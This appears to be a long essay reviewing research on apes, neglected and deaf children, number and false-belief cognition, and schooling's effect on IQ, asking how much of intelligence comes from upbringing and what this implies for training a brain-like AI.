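The reply leaves out upbringing, another possible reason for the uneven gap. Leavens, Bard and Hopkins (2017), in *The mismeasure of ape social cognition*, argue that the children had spent their whole lives among people who point at things and hand them over, while most apes in such studies had not. Babies need about nine months to learn to follow a point to something nearby, and almost twice as long to follow one to something behind them. An ape without that experience would do badly on many of the social tasks but could still do well on the physical ones, which is roughly what Herrmann and colleagues found. Leavens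 and colleagues compare this with early intelligence testing in the American army, when psychologists took recent immigrants' low scores as a sign of low native ability, even though the immigrants knew little English.

They also object that the apes and children differed in age, but in the 2014 study the ages matched. Their argument about experience is harder to answer. In an earlier experiment on pointing, children did better than apes on average, but two apes that had grown up in human surroundings, an orangutan called Chantek and a chimpanzee called Erika, did about as well as the children.

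Two animals are weak evidence, but a larger comparison gave a similar result. Russell, Lyn and Schaeffer (2011), in *The Role of Socio-Communicative Rearing Environments*, compared apes from ordinary zoo and laboratory conditions with apes that people had raised in a setting full of communication. The apes raised by people did better overall, especially on communication, and scored much like the two-and-a-half-year-olds in the 2007 study. Even Tomasello and Call (2008), who defended comparisons between apes and children, noted some evidence, mostly from apes raised by humans, that captive apes have more cognitive skills than wild ones.

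This weakens the claim that the social gap is mainly innate. It doesn't weaken the case for upbringing, because it suggests that toddlers owe some of their early social skill to how people have treated them.

### Monkeys on the same tests

If the battery measures intelligence well, monkeys should do worse than apes on at least some of it, because their brains are smaller for their body size. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave the 16 tasks to 13 long-tailed macaques and five olive baboons. They found no significant difference between the monkeys and the apes in quantities, social learning or communication. Chimpanzees did better than macaques on space and better than both monkey species on causality, though the difference in causality was mainly because no monkey used the stick. The macaques did better than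 both ape species on theory of mind.

Schmitt and colleagues suggested that the social tasks, many of which came from research on child development, might be too hard to reveal differences between monkeys and apes, and that the physical tasks might be too easy. They didn't conclude that macaques understand other minds better than chimpanzees do. Looking up when someone else looks up may be a reflex, and an animal can find the right cup by choosing the one nearest the experimenter's hand. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports a similar result for ravens.

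The study included only 18 monkeys, so it could have missed real differences. But if the battery can't reliably distinguish baboons from chimpanzees, similar scores for chimpanzees and children on its physical half are weak evidence that the two are equally able. Harder tests might reveal the general advantage that Cantlon and Piantadosi expect. The evidence on copying is stronger, since children copied the demonstrator most of the time, while apes seldom did and monkeys almost never did.

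### Chimpanzees raised in human homes

The test battery compared animals that differed in both their brains and their upbringing. Raising a chimpanzee in a human family makes its upbringing much more similar to a child's, which helps separate the effects of the two. In 1931 the psychologist Winthrop Kellogg and his wife Luella took in Gua, a chimpanzee aged seven and a half months, and for nine months raised her alongside their ten-month-old son, Donald. Kellogg later wrote that such experiments were meant to find out how far an ape could go in "absorbing the civilizing influences of the environment". Gua learned to point to her nose when asked where it was, and to pictures of things when somebody named them. She never learned to talk, but Donald copied some of her noises.

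Keith and Catherine Hayes tried harder with Viki, a chimpanzee they raised from infancy in the late 1940s. After long training, which included shaping her lips by hand, she could say about four words, including "mama" and "cup", and they were hard to make out.

Speech is a poor test of intelligence in chimpanzees, which have little control over their voices, so later researchers tried sign language. Lucy, born in 1964, grew up with a psychotherapist's family in Oklahoma, ate with silverware, dressed herself and learned 140 signs. That is impressive for a chimpanzee, but a six-year-old child knows thousands of words and combines them into new sentences. Researchers still argue about how much language the signing apes had, but no home-raised ape has come close to the abilities of a human adult.

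Even Leavens and colleagues, who reject most claims about differences between apes and humans, accept that exposure to speech doesn't make an ape speak. They also say that every ape raised in unusually close contact with people has learned to point. A human upbringing can therefore change an ape in ways that matter, but it isn't enough to produce human abilities. Gua's case alone would be weak evidence that it isn't enough, since the experiment started late and stopped early, and she died at three. Viki and Lucy are better evidence because they had years of human company.

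The home-raised apes are also a problem for a simple version of the cultural intelligence hypothesis. If some of them match toddlers on tests of social skill, as Russell and colleagues found, and still don't develop as children do, then a lack of those early social skills can't fully explain the difference. They may be unable to hold and combine what people show them, or they may lack motives that the tests don't measure, such as the wish to go on learning from people without a reward.

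### Whether social drives belong to the learning algorithm

A rule for changing connections in response to experience doesn't determine what the learner will look at or want. A team that copied only the cortex's way of learning, without the parts of the brain that Byrnes thinks work from birth, might therefore build an excellent learner with no particular interest in people. If a human upbringing works partly because children are driven to attend to people, copy them and ask them questions, that learner could lack something the upbringing depends on.

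An experiment on pointing suggests that willingness to attend can matter as much as ability. Melis, Rossano and colleagues (2026), in *Chimpanzees follow human pointing when attention is engaged*, gave nine sanctuary chimpanzees a key that would open one of two boxes. One box held tools needed to get some grapes, and a person squatting midway between the boxes pointed to that box. When she pointed in silence, the chimpanzees chose correctly 53 percent of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. When she also called the chimpanzee's name and made the grunts that chimpanzees make over food, they chose correctly 73 percent of the time. When she looked and grunted but did not point, they chose correctly 46 percent of the time.

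Melis and colleagues conclude that chimpanzees can understand a helpful gesture but pay little attention to others while looking for food, unless the others are competitors. They suspect that apes raised by humans do better on such tasks mainly because they pay attention to people more readily. They also cite a study of 138 chimpanzees in which rearing history made no difference to success with pointing, which counts against the idea that apes need long practice with the gesture. Their own experiment shows that a learner can fail to use a teacher it is capable of understanding. But the experiment was small, only three animals individually performed clearly above chance, and it can't show whether the name or the grunts made the difference.

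The inclination to copy may also matter because it preserves steps the learner doesn't understand. Apes often solve a problem in their own way, which is sensible when the problem involves a plastic tube. But a learner that kept only the steps it understood in a task like making manioc safe might drop the ones that remove the poison. There is less evidence about asking for help. According to *Postnatal dependency as the foundation of social learning in humans*, adult apes mostly tolerate being watched and seldom actively help the young to learn, so a young chimpanzee that asked for help would rarely get much.

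Someone who believes in general intelligence can reply that a good enough learner wouldn't need special drives. It would discover that people know where things are and how they work, and it would listen to them because that knowledge is useful. A human baby has many opportunities to discover this, because it can do so little for itself that nearly everything it wants comes through other people, whereas young apes can move about much sooner. Home-raised apes also learn to point, presumably because pointing gets results. Melis and colleagues describe an experiment in which two-year-olds followed an adult's pointing but did no better than chance when another two-year-old pointed. The children might have learned whose advice is worth taking, although an inborn preference for adults would also explain the result.

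This reply is less persuasive for a learner just starting out than for one that already understands some of what people say, because speech is only noise until a learner has heard a great deal of it. A general urge to predict what happens next might keep a machine listening, but the same urge could keep it watching leaves move in the wind. The psychologist Cecilia Heyes takes a middle position. She thinks children learn even imitation and mind-reading from other people, and that genes contribute stronger general learning, a more sociable temperament and a bias toward faces and voices. If she is right, learning from others does require some built-in drives, but they are quite simple.

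Apes' failure to learn as children do could come from weak drives, limited capacity or both, so it can't settle the question. For a machine, the drives look easier to supply than the capacity. A preference for voices takes far less information to specify than a language does, and a programmer could reward the machine for attending to people or give it nothing else to attend to. It may be harder to find out which drives are missing. Programmers would notice early if a learner ignored speech, but one that copied too selectively, or stopped asking questions once it could get by, might seem normal until well into its upbringing.

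## What children lack when care or language is missing

The chimpanzees Viki and Lucy spent years in human homes without becoming human. The opposite case is a child who has a human brain but misses part of the usual upbringing. Chollet relied on such cases in his 2017 essay. In a passage that MIRI reprinted, he wrote that children who grow up in the wild "become effectively animals" and can't learn human behavior or language afterwards. Even if he is right, such cases can't show whether the children lacked a trigger for development or the content that an upbringing teaches, since missing either does damage.

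The neuroscientist William Greenough and two colleagues drew a related distinction in 1987 between two ways the brain stores experience. *Experience-expectant* growth relies on input that every normal member of the species meets, such as patterned light. The young brain grows more connections than it will keep, and the input determines which survive. *Experience-dependent* growth stores information that differs between individuals, such as where to find food, and the brain forms new connections for it whenever they are needed. Expected input usually has to come on time. A baby born with dense cataracts may never see sharply if surgeons remove them several years late, but people can still learn their way around a new city at fifty.

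Expected experience often triggers development and individual experience often supplies content, but one input can do both. Nearly every child grows up with a language, so development can come to rely on exposure to some language, though not to French in particular. Exposure to French could therefore trigger a general ability to use language and also supply several thousand words that no gene contains.

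### Feral children and Genie

The cases Chollet had in mind are hard to learn from. In about 1800, a boy of around twelve came out of the woods in southern France. The physician Jean Itard named him Victor and taught him for about five years. Victor learned to recognize some written words but never to speak. Philippe Pinel, a leading doctor of the day, thought the boy had been disabled from birth, which could also be why someone abandoned him. Amala and Kamala were two girls who supposedly lived with wolves in Bengal until 1920. Most of what we know about them comes from the missionary who took them in, and later investigators doubted much of his story.

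Genie's case has far better records. Authorities in Los Angeles found her in 1970, when she was 13. Her father had kept her tied up in a closed room since she was about 20 months old, and beat her if she made a noise. She later learned many words and put them together, but she never mastered ordinary grammar. That fits the idea that children need language input by a certain age. But she had also been underfed and terrorized for more than eleven years, and a doctor had suspected a disability before the confinement began.

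A less famous case turned out differently. The sociologist Kingsley Davis described a girl he called Isabelle, whose family in Ohio had hidden her away with her mother, who was deaf and didn't speak, until Isabelle was six and a half. The first specialists who saw her thought she was severely disabled, but within about two years she had caught up with other children her age. Her mother's company may have made the difference, or being rescued at six instead of thirteen, but one case isn't enough to tell.

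### Romanian children who left institutions

Better evidence comes from Romania, where well over 100,000 children were living in state institutions when the communist government fell in 1989. Staff fed and washed them but rarely played with or talked to them.

In 2001 the researchers Charles Nelson, Nathan Fox and Charles Zeanah began the Bucharest Early Intervention Project. They recruited 136 children, aged 22 months on average, from the city's six institutions for young children, excluding those with genetic syndromes or signs of fetal alcohol syndrome. According to *Stress sensitization among severely neglected children and protection by social enrichment*, they drew names from a hat to decide who would go to a foster family and who would stay. Each group had 68 children. The groups hadn't differed significantly beforehand in weight, head size or scores on developmental tests, according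 to *Foster Care Leads to Lower Irritability Among Adolescents*. The researchers also followed 72 Bucharest children who had always lived with their own families.

At four and a half, the average IQ was 73 among the children who had stayed in the institution, 81 among those in foster care and 109 among children from ordinary families. Because children were assigned to foster care at random, the foster families very probably caused the eight-point gain, which shows that early care affects general ability. *Early stress exposure* mentions signs that leaving an institution earlier helped more.

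The other 28 points are harder to interpret. Nobody had randomly assigned children to institutions in the first place, and those who ended up there may have had a worse start before birth or differed genetically from the comparison children. The difference in care between the trial's two groups also shrank over time, because the researchers didn't stop children in the institutional group from leaving. *Early deprivation disruption of associative learning is a developmental pathway to depression* reports that by about age 12, children in the trial had spent anywhere from 4 to 100 percent of their lives in an institution. Later comparisons between the two groups therefore probably understate the effect of care. The review *Interventions that address institutional child maltreatment* assessed six of the project's reports and rated all of them as raising some concerns about bias.

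The psychiatrist Michael Rutter and his colleagues followed a different group, 165 children whom English families adopted from Romania in the early 1990s, most of them straight from institutions. The researchers compared these children with 52 others adopted within Britain before the age of six months. Many of the Romanian children were far behind when they arrived. Those who had spent less than six months in an institution caught up almost completely. Those who had been there longer were much more likely to have an IQ below 80 at ages six and eleven, but this difference disappeared by early adulthood. Poor attention, autism-like traits and an unusual lack of reserve with strangers lasted into adulthood in many of them.

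Recovery wasn't complete even in intelligence. *Can Children Catch up from the Consequences of Undernourishment?* describes a later study in which adults from this background still had lower IQs on average, and differences in brain structure partly explained the gap. The two results are compatible if few of the adoptees remained far behind but many remained a little behind.

If neglected children lacked only content, good families and ordinary schools should eventually have supplied it. The slow recovery in IQ somewhat fits this explanation. The lasting trouble with attention and strangers looks more like the result of a trigger that came too late, or of damage from hunger and stress. Timing can't fully distinguish these explanations, because skills build on one another, and a child who lacked only content may still fall further behind after missing simple skills early. Damage matters least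 for a machine, because a program can't go hungry. If a training run goes wrong because some input came late, its programmers can start again from a saved copy.

### Deaf children who invent signs

The institutions withheld both care and conversation. Deaf children with hearing parents often get normal care but no language they can perceive, so studying them helps separate the effects of the two. *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding* (Gagne and Coppola, 2017) reports that 90 to 95 percent of deaf children have hearing parents who don't know a sign language. Some of these children, with no school for the deaf nearby, reach adulthood without learning any shared language.

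Deaf children who have no access to a language still communicate with their families through gestures they make up, known as *home sign*. Home sign is more than mime, because the children put their gestures in a regular order that their mothers' gestures don't have. But *Children Creating Language* (Senghas and Coppola, 2001) reports that there is no known case of one person creating a complete language alone.

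Groups of deaf children have done better. Deaf people in Nicaragua had little contact with one another before the 1970s, when a school in Managua began admitting them. By 1983, that school and a vocational school had more than 400 deaf pupils between them, though *The organization of verb meaning in Lengua de Señas Nicaragüense (LSN)* gives a count of about 250. The teachers tried to teach them to lip-read and speak Spanish, with little success. But the children pooled their gestures on the buses and in the schoolyard, and these soon grew into a simple shared sign language. New children arrived every year and learned it from the older ones.

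To find out who had turned this into a language with a developed grammar, Senghas and Coppola studied how signers use space. Signing both "see" and "pay" toward the left can show that the same man was seen and paid. Spoken Spanish has nothing like this, so the children couldn't have borrowed it from their teachers. The researchers asked 24 signers to watch a two-minute cartoon and retell it to a deaf friend. Signers who had joined the community by 1983 linked signs this way 0.63 times per verb, compared with 0.88 times for those who had joined later.

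The later group had less practice, with an average of eight years of signing compared with fourteen, so experience doesn't explain its lead. Both groups used space for other purposes about equally often, so the later group wasn't simply moving their hands about more. The improvement came from people who had started signing by the age of ten. Those who had started later did no better than late starters in the first group. Splitting 24 people by age and date of arrival leaves only about four in each subgroup, so the exact numbers mean little, but young children seem to have learned an irregular system and made it more regular.

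Senghas and Coppola suggest that a lone child may be able to create a language but not have enough time to do so before language learning becomes harder. A series of children, each building on the older ones' work, would have enough time. A lone child also has nobody to sign with who uses the system as their main language. Home signers' relatives gesture to them but never to each other.

### Exact numbers

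Home signers live among people who count, so they can show whether seeing others use numbers is enough to learn them. *Number without a language model* (Spaepen, Coppola and colleagues, 2011) tested four Nicaraguan home signers aged 20 to 29. All four had jobs and handled money, and they knew that a 20-unit bill was worth more than a 10-unit one. When they retold short cartoons, they held up fingers to show how many things there had been, but sometimes held up the wrong number. One showed nine fingers for ten sheep.

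When the home signers could look at a card for as long as they wanted, they held up the right number of fingers every time for one, two or three objects, but only 44 percent of the time for more. They did no better when they didn't have to communicate a number but only had to lay out as many poker chips as the researcher had, or knock on her fist as often as she had knocked on theirs. On those tasks they were right 93 percent of the time up to three and 33 percent of the time above that. Four hearing Nicaraguans who hadn't been to school got 91 percent of the larger numbers right by counting, and two deaf users of American Sign Language got 94 percent. So neither deafness nor a lack of schooling can be the main reason for the home signers' errors.

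The home signers did understand that a group of things has an exact size, but they had no dependable way to work it out. The researcher put objects in a box, showed the number on her fingers, and then stirred the objects, took one out or doubled them. The home signers almost always repeated her gesture if the number hadn't changed and never did if it had. They had also worked out part of a method, since they matched fingers to objects they could see, but none of them used their fingers to keep track of knocks, where it would have helped most.

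Studies of Amazonian peoples with few number words provide similar but less clear evidence. *Numerical Cognition Without Words* (Gordon, 2004) reports that speakers of Pirahã, a Brazilian language with words for "roughly one", "roughly two" and "many", did very badly at matching quantities above three. Their errors grew in proportion to the quantity, as they do when people estimate. Other researchers later found that the Pirahã could match larger sets if the objects were visible and could be paired one by one. The Pirahã may also have little reason to keep exact counts, so it isn't clear that the missing words caused the difficulty.

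Pitt, Gibson and Piantadosi (2022), in *Exact Number Concepts Are Limited to the Verbal Count Range*, avoided much of this problem by comparing people within one society, the Tsimane' of Bolivia. Fifteen of the adults they tested could count to between six and 20, and another fifteen could count to at least 40. When the matching tasks became harder, people tended to switch from exact answers to estimates near the highest number they could count to. This is still a correlation, and adults who care more about exact quantities may have learned more number words for that reason.

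da Silva Sinha, Kamaiura Sabino and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical cognition in speakers of an Amazonian language*, studied the Awetý of Brazil. An earlier description had said that they could count only to five or ten, but the language turned out to have number expressions up to twenty. Twelve Awetý speakers did about as well as twelve speakers of Brazilian Portuguese on tasks within that range. The study didn't test larger numbers, so it can't show whether their accuracy would have dropped after twenty.

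The main evidence against a special role for words comes from Australian children who spoke Warlpiri or Anindilyakwa, languages without words for large exact numbers. They did as well on number tasks as English-speaking children in Melbourne. *Verbal counting and the timing of number acquisition* explains that the Warlpiri and Anindilyakwa speakers used the layout of the objects, while the Melbourne children mostly relied on words. Exact number therefore seems to require some method of keeping track, which could be spatial layout, words or notches on a stick. But few people appear to invent a general method, even when people around them have one.

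### Mistaken beliefs

If a man leaves his keys on the table and a friend moves them while he is out, he will look on the table when he comes back. Most children can predict this by about age five. Psychologists call such problems *false-belief tasks* and use them to test whether someone understands that another person's beliefs can be wrong.

In *Language promotes false-belief understanding*, Pyers and Senghas (2009) gave signers in Nicaragua a false-belief task that used pictures and very little language. As Scientific American described it, the pictures showed two boys putting a toy under a bed. One boy left and the other moved the toy, and the signer had to choose the picture that came next. Adults who had learned the early form of the language as children mostly failed, although they had decades of experience with people. They also used few signs for mental states such as knowing and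 thinking. Pyers and Senghas followed the signers for two years, and those whose language developed in that time also got better at the task. Following the same people over time gives stronger evidence than comparing two groups.

Gagne and Coppola tried to make the problem easier to grasp. Each participant first reached for a matchbox to light a candle or cigarette and found a key inside. A newcomer then sat down, and the participant earned money for guessing what the newcomer would do with the matchbox. All four home signers guessed that the newcomer would take it to a lock. They also failed a similar test with fake cookies, but they easily worked out what someone across a table could see.

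This result is less impressive because many of the other participants failed too. Of eight hearing adults with little or no schooling, only three passed the matchbox test and four passed the cookie test. With so few people, chance could account for the difference. If three of the twelve people in the two groups had passed the matchbox test at random, all three would have been hearing adults about a quarter of the time. Among six signers from the first Nicaraguan cohort, one passed the matchbox test and three passed the cookie test. Five of the six had taken part in an earlier study, and their performance hadn't improved in the ten years since.

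The philosopher Endre Begby doubts that false-belief tests reveal much about how people understand each other. In *Theory of mind deficits in language delayed deaf subjects?* (2023), he points out that deaf people who learned to sign late ask questions, tell others things they don't know and play games that depend on who has seen what, all of which require some grasp of what is in another person's mind. However, *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning* argues that the delays can't be explained just by children failing to follow the instructions, because they appear on nearly wordless tests too. There is also some evidence from brain scans. In *Reduced neural selectivity for mental states in deaf children with delayed exposure*, Richardson, Koster-Hale and colleagues (2020) found that brain regions involved in thinking about minds responded less selectively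 in deaf children who had learned American Sign Language late.

Both sides could be right if ordinary social life gives people a working sense of what others see and want, while language helps them reason explicitly about a belief they know is false. Learning words such as "think" might give people the ability to reason this way, or conversation might only give them practice in using it. The Nicaraguan evidence can't show which is right, because signers who learned the new signs were presumably also having richer conversations.

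Discover's *New Nicaraguan sign language shows how language affects thought* describes an experiment in which researchers hid a token in the corner of a small room with one red wall, then blindfolded people and spun them round. Adults who had learned the newer form of Nicaraguan Sign Language, which has more consistent signs for location, were better at finding the token than those who had learned the older form.

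### How much information an upbringing carries

Yudkowsky's comparison with vision also applies to Genie and the neglected babies. Their need for company doesn't show how much information that company would have provided. He argues that if the visual cortex got all its information from its input, it should work easily with an octopus's eyes, and he expects it wouldn't. A brain system can therefore depend on input and still inherit a great deal of its structure.

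The comparison with light is a good reply to the argument from feral children, but it works better for some parts of an upbringing than for others. Development could evolve to depend only on things that nearly every child met for a very long time, such as faces, care and people communicating. It could not have evolved to depend on number words, since many societies have managed with hardly any, or on writing, which is only a few thousand years old. The comparison therefore fails for skills like these, and people have to get the method from somewhere other than their genes.

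A skill can take children years to learn even when very little of it has to come from outside. To count to 999, English speakers need only 28 different number words (one to nineteen, the eight tens from twenty to ninety, and "hundred") and a rule for combining them. Yet the World Economic Forum's *How language affects how we think about numbers* (2022) reports that children in industrialized societies start learning to count at about two and understand it well at four or five, while Tsimane' children start at about five and finish at about eight. The length of a childhood is therefore a poor guide to how much information a machine would have to be given.

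### What the Nicaraguan children had to work with

Byrnes draws a stronger conclusion from the birth of Nicaraguan Sign Language. He says that children who have never been exposed to a grammatical language simply create one when they grow up together. He was replying to a reader who argued, in a discussion of his 2025 essay, that even a perfect copy of the brain's learning algorithm would do nothing interesting without a good training environment and other people to imitate. The reader said that humans took centuries or millennia to develop language, so we shouldn't expect a program to do it quickly.

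Imitation can't explain what happened in Managua. The younger children used grammar that the older ones hadn't shown them, and this change took less than twenty years. A learner that could only copy its examples would have kept the old signs and their irregularities. The reader's estimate of how long it takes to invent a language also looks too high, at least for modern brains.

But the children had more to work with than Byrnes's summary suggests. They arrived with gestures from home and had hundreds of schoolmates to sign with. The younger ones had a model, though a poor one, and copied most of it before improving it. All the children lived among people who already talked, traded and counted, so they knew what sorts of things there were to communicate. The first children's language still lacked many signs for thinking and knowing, and if Pyers and Senghas are right, this gap held back some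 of its users for decades.

Programmers could give a brain-like AI companions by running many copies of it together. If Senghas and Coppola are right that a lone child mainly runs out of time, a program that kept learning as fast as a young child might need fewer companions. But it would still need a reason to communicate and something to communicate about. Creating a grammar is a much smaller task than creating mathematics or medicine, so the children's success is little evidence of how long it would take to reinvent those.

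### Which inputs are triggers and which are content

The evidence suggests different answers for different abilities.

| Ability | Input it seems to need | Trigger or content |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing | Light in early life | Trigger |
| Steady attention and normal caution with strangers | Responsive care in the first years | Probably a trigger, though hunger and stress may explain part of the harm |
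| Putting gestures in a regular order | Somebody to communicate with | Trigger |
| The grammar of a full language | A language, or a group of children with time to make one | Partly both |
| A particular vocabulary | The words other people use | Content |
| Exact numbers above about four | A counting routine or another way to keep track | Content, but not much of it |
| Predicting what a mistaken person will do | Conversation, perhaps with words for beliefs | Unclear |

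Grammar is the hardest case to classify. The Nicaraguan children needed each other's company to acquire a grammar, but they created that grammar themselves rather than getting it from adults. This would encourage an engineer who wanted to leave out human teachers, but not one who wanted to train a single program on its own.

The table leaves out general intelligence, the subject of Chollet's claim, because these studies hardly measured it. Home signers are better evidence on it than feral children. They grew up without a shared language and with almost no schooling, but they earned a living, had friends and, in Spaepen and colleagues' tests, could rotate shapes in their heads as well as their hearing siblings and friends. They were plainly nothing like "animals", but they had spent their lives watching competent people at work and could have learned a great deal that way. The studies don't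 show how well they would have handled a long argument or a new trade that nobody could demonstrate to them.

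## What schooling adds, and what heritability does not show

Most people now learn at school to follow a long written argument. Schooling is also easier to study than neglect, because governments sometimes lengthen it for everyone at once. Researchers can then compare people just young enough to be affected with people slightly too old, usually by IQ test.

An IQ test sets problems such as completing patterns, explaining words and repeating lists of digits. *Students' intelligence test results after six and sixteen months of irregular schooling* quotes the psychologist Linda Gottfredson's definition of intelligence, which includes reasoning, planning, learning quickly and "figuring out" what to do. This is close to what Byrnes means by general intelligence. Testers compare each person's raw result with those of others the same age. They set the average at 100 and the standard deviation, which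 measures how widely scores spread, at 15, so about two-thirds of adults score between 85 and 115, and only about 2.5 percent score above 130, as Sparks noted in *Assessment Report Roundup* (2018).

An IQ score ranks a person against a comparison group, as a runner's place in a race ranks the runner but doesn't measure speed. It leaves out whatever everyone in the group has in common, such as being able to read. It also leaves out most of what adults know how to do, from wiring a house to calming a frightened child.

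### The effect of an extra year

People with more schooling have higher IQs, partly because children who do well on tests stay in school longer. *How much does education improve intelligence?* (Ritchie and Tucker-Drob, 2018) combined 142 estimates from studies that tried to correct for this in one of three ways.

| Method | Who the studies compared | Participants | Gain per extra year (IQ points) |
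|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier test | People with the same score in youth but different amounts of later education | 51,645 | 1.2 |
| Change in the law | People who had to stay in school longer and people who didn't | 456,963 | 2.1 |
| Birthday cutoff | Children of nearly the same age in different grades | 107,204 | 5.2 |

Norway's school reform is a good example of the second method. In the 1960s the country raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine, but some districts made the change earlier than others. Researchers compared districts using the intelligence test that young men took when they entered military service, and estimated a gain of 3.7 points per extra year of school. The third method compares children born a few days before the school cutoff date with those born a few days after it, who start school a year later. An Israeli study of this kind, with more than 12,000 children,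 found that a year of school raised scores about twice as much as a year of age did.

The 5.2-point figure needs the most caution. Many of the birthday studies used tests of reading, arithmetic and other school subjects, where the gain was 6.2 points, compared with 3.8 on other tests. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob found no study of this kind that checked whether the gains lasted into adulthood. The problem with the 1.2-point figure is that a single test measures ability imperfectly, so among teenagers with the same score, those who go on to university were probably a little more able to begin with. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* reanalyzes this kind of data and finds that the apparent effect of higher education shrinks once the model accounts for this measurement error.

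The estimates from changes in the law are probably the best guide. *Education, intelligence and Alzheimer's disease* uses gene variants linked to longer schooling and gives a similar estimate of about 2.4 points a year, although some of those variants may also affect intelligence directly.

Gains of two points a year may not add up to 24 points over twelve years of school, because later years may add less than earlier ones. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob knew of no rigorous study that tested whether the gains add up in this way. The studies also provide little evidence about the effect of having no schooling at all, since nearly everyone in them had been to school for years.

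The timing of the gains makes schooling look more like content than a trigger. Triggers usually have to come early, but in the studies of legal changes, an extra year of school seemed to help about as much in the late teens as at seven or eight. Ritchie told Education Week (2018) that the researchers couldn't identify any critical period. The gains were also still detectable in people in their seventies and eighties.

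### General ability or particular skills

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on the others. Psychologists summarize this tendency with a statistical factor called *g*, or general intelligence. Schooling could raise *g* and so improve performance on all the tests, or it could raise the total score by improving separate skills.

Ritchie, Bates and Deary (2015), in *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability*, tested whether education raises general cognitive ability (*g*) or only particular skills. They studied 1,091 Scots, most of whom had taken an intelligence test at the age of 11 in 1947. At about 70 they took ten tests, including the childhood one again. The researchers compared three models. In the first, education raised *g*, which then raised all the scores. In the second, education raised only particular scores, with no effect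 on *g*. The third combined the two. The second model fitted best. People with more education did better than their childhood scores predicted on seven of the ten tests, above all in remembering a story, but not on tests such as repeating digits backward.

This evidence comes from a single group of people, and nobody assigned them to longer or shorter schooling. But it suggests that a higher IQ after more schooling doesn't necessarily mean better general reasoning.

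More recent studies have mixed results. *School changes minds* (2026) combines 12 birthday-cutoff studies of *executive function*, abilities such as resisting an impulse and switching between rules. A year of school improved it by about a quarter of a standard deviation, equivalent to 3.6 IQ points. *Education Is Positively and Causally Linked With Spatial Navigation Ability* uses changes in the school-leaving age to argue that education improves people's ability to find their way, which few schools teach. *No effect of additional education on long-term brain structure* examined the British reform of 1972, which raised the leaving age from 15 to 16, and found no trace of the extra year in later brain scans. Such scans show the size and shape of brain regions but would miss most changes in individual connections between neurons, so people could have learned a great deal without the scans showing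 it.

If schooling mainly improves particular skills, Byrnes's distinction between knowledge and the ability to acquire it is easier to defend. But some of those skills, such as remembering a long explanation, make it easier to work out almost anything.

### The rise in test scores

Average IQ scores rose through most of the twentieth century, a trend called the *Flynn effect* after James Flynn, who documented it in the 1980s. *Generational IQ test score changes and the positive manifold of intelligence* puts the rise at about three points a decade overall. Scores for reasoning with unfamiliar material rose by three or four points a decade, while scores for vocabulary and general knowledge rose by about two. Testers periodically reset the average to 100, so the rise shows up only when people take an old test.

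At that rate, the average person of a century ago would score about 70 by today's standards, low enough to suggest an intellectual disability. It is hard to believe that half the population was disabled, since these people ran farms and businesses. *Confirming the Cognition of Rising Scores* explains that tests often don't measure quite the same thing in different generations, so equal scores can reflect different abilities. *To g or Not to g?* followed scores on separate parts of a children's test between 1957 and 1999 and found that they didn't rise in proportion to how closely each part was related to *g*. Some of the rise may therefore come from habits that the tests reward, such as treating a row of meaningless shapes as a problem worth solving.

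Researchers disagree about what caused the rise in scores. According to *Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g*, the most common explanations are better nutrition around birth, better medical care and better schooling. *The secular trend of intelligence test scores* adds smaller families, less lead in people's blood, more familiarity with technology, and marriage between people from more distant populations. Ritchie thought schooling was plausibly one of the mechanisms, but his analysis couldn't prove it. Scores have also stopped rising or begun to fall in several countries, including Denmark and Norway, where children still go to school. The rise is good evidence that conditions can shift a whole population's scores, but it doesn't strongly support teaching as the main cause.

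### Luria's villagers and the people who questioned him

The idea that school changes how people reason is older than the discovery of the Flynn effect. In the early 1930s the Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria visited villages in Central Asia where the government was setting up schools and collective farms. He told people that all bears in the far north, where there is snow, are white, and that Novaya Zemlya is there. Then he asked what color the bears in Novaya Zemlya were. Many villagers who couldn't read declined to answer, saying they had never been there and he should ask someone who had. People with even a little schooling usually said the bears were white. Luria concluded that literacy and the new way of life had made abstract reasoning possible.

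His groups differed in too many ways to show which change mattered, because the villagers who could read had often also been to school and worked on a collective farm. The psychologists Sylvia Scribner and Michael Cole later separated the effects of reading and schooling by studying the Vai people of Liberia, some of whom read and write a script of their own that they learn from relatives or friends. They found that literacy in this script did little to improve performance on tests of abstract reasoning, while schooling did more, particularly when people had to explain their answers.

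Other critics doubt that Luria's villagers lacked the ability. Kroupin, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *The cultural construction of “executive function”*, mention studies in which people without schooling solved such problems much more easily when the researcher set them in an imaginary world. Presumably they could already draw the conclusion but saw no point in reasoning about real bears on a stranger's word. School gets children used to accepting a premise for the sake of the exercise, a useful habit that a few minutes of explanation can sometimes supply.

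Some differences are harder to remove. Kroupin, Henrich and colleagues gave standard tests of executive function to 283 children from Britain, Bolivia and the Kunene region on the border between Namibia and Angola. In one test, children sort cards by one rule, such as color, and then have to switch to another, such as shape. Most British children can switch by age five. Among children over ten, all the British children and 40 of the 41 Kunene children who went to good schools switched, but 7 of 20 unschooled Kunene children kept using the first rule. On another test, most of the children without good schooling couldn't repeat even two words in reverse order, although the researchers explained the task up to four times.

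Kroupin and colleagues argue that the tests partly measure a skill that schools happen to require, which is following arbitrary rules about things that don't matter. They don't think these children had poor self-control, since ten-year-olds in Kunene look after livestock and younger siblings, which British five-year-olds can't do. Nobody assigned the Kunene children to school at random, so those who went may have differed in other ways too. Still, the gaps are much larger than the modest gain from one extra year of school reported in *School changes minds*. One likely reason is that the birthday studies compare children who all live among schooled adults, while many of the Kunene children had neither school nor schooled parents.

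### Twenty years without a classroom

*The life history of human foraging* (Koster, McElreath and colleagues, 2020) estimates how hunting skill changes with age, using about 23,000 records of hunts by more than 1,800 people at 40 places, from the Canadian Arctic to New Guinea. These estimates provide a way to check whether schools cause the long human apprenticeship by keeping young people from real work.

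The average hunter's skill peaked at 33. He already had 89 percent of his maximum skill at 18 and didn't fall below that level until after 56. The average peak age ranged from 24 at two sites, in Peru and Papua New Guinea, to 45 among the Valley Bisa of Zambia.

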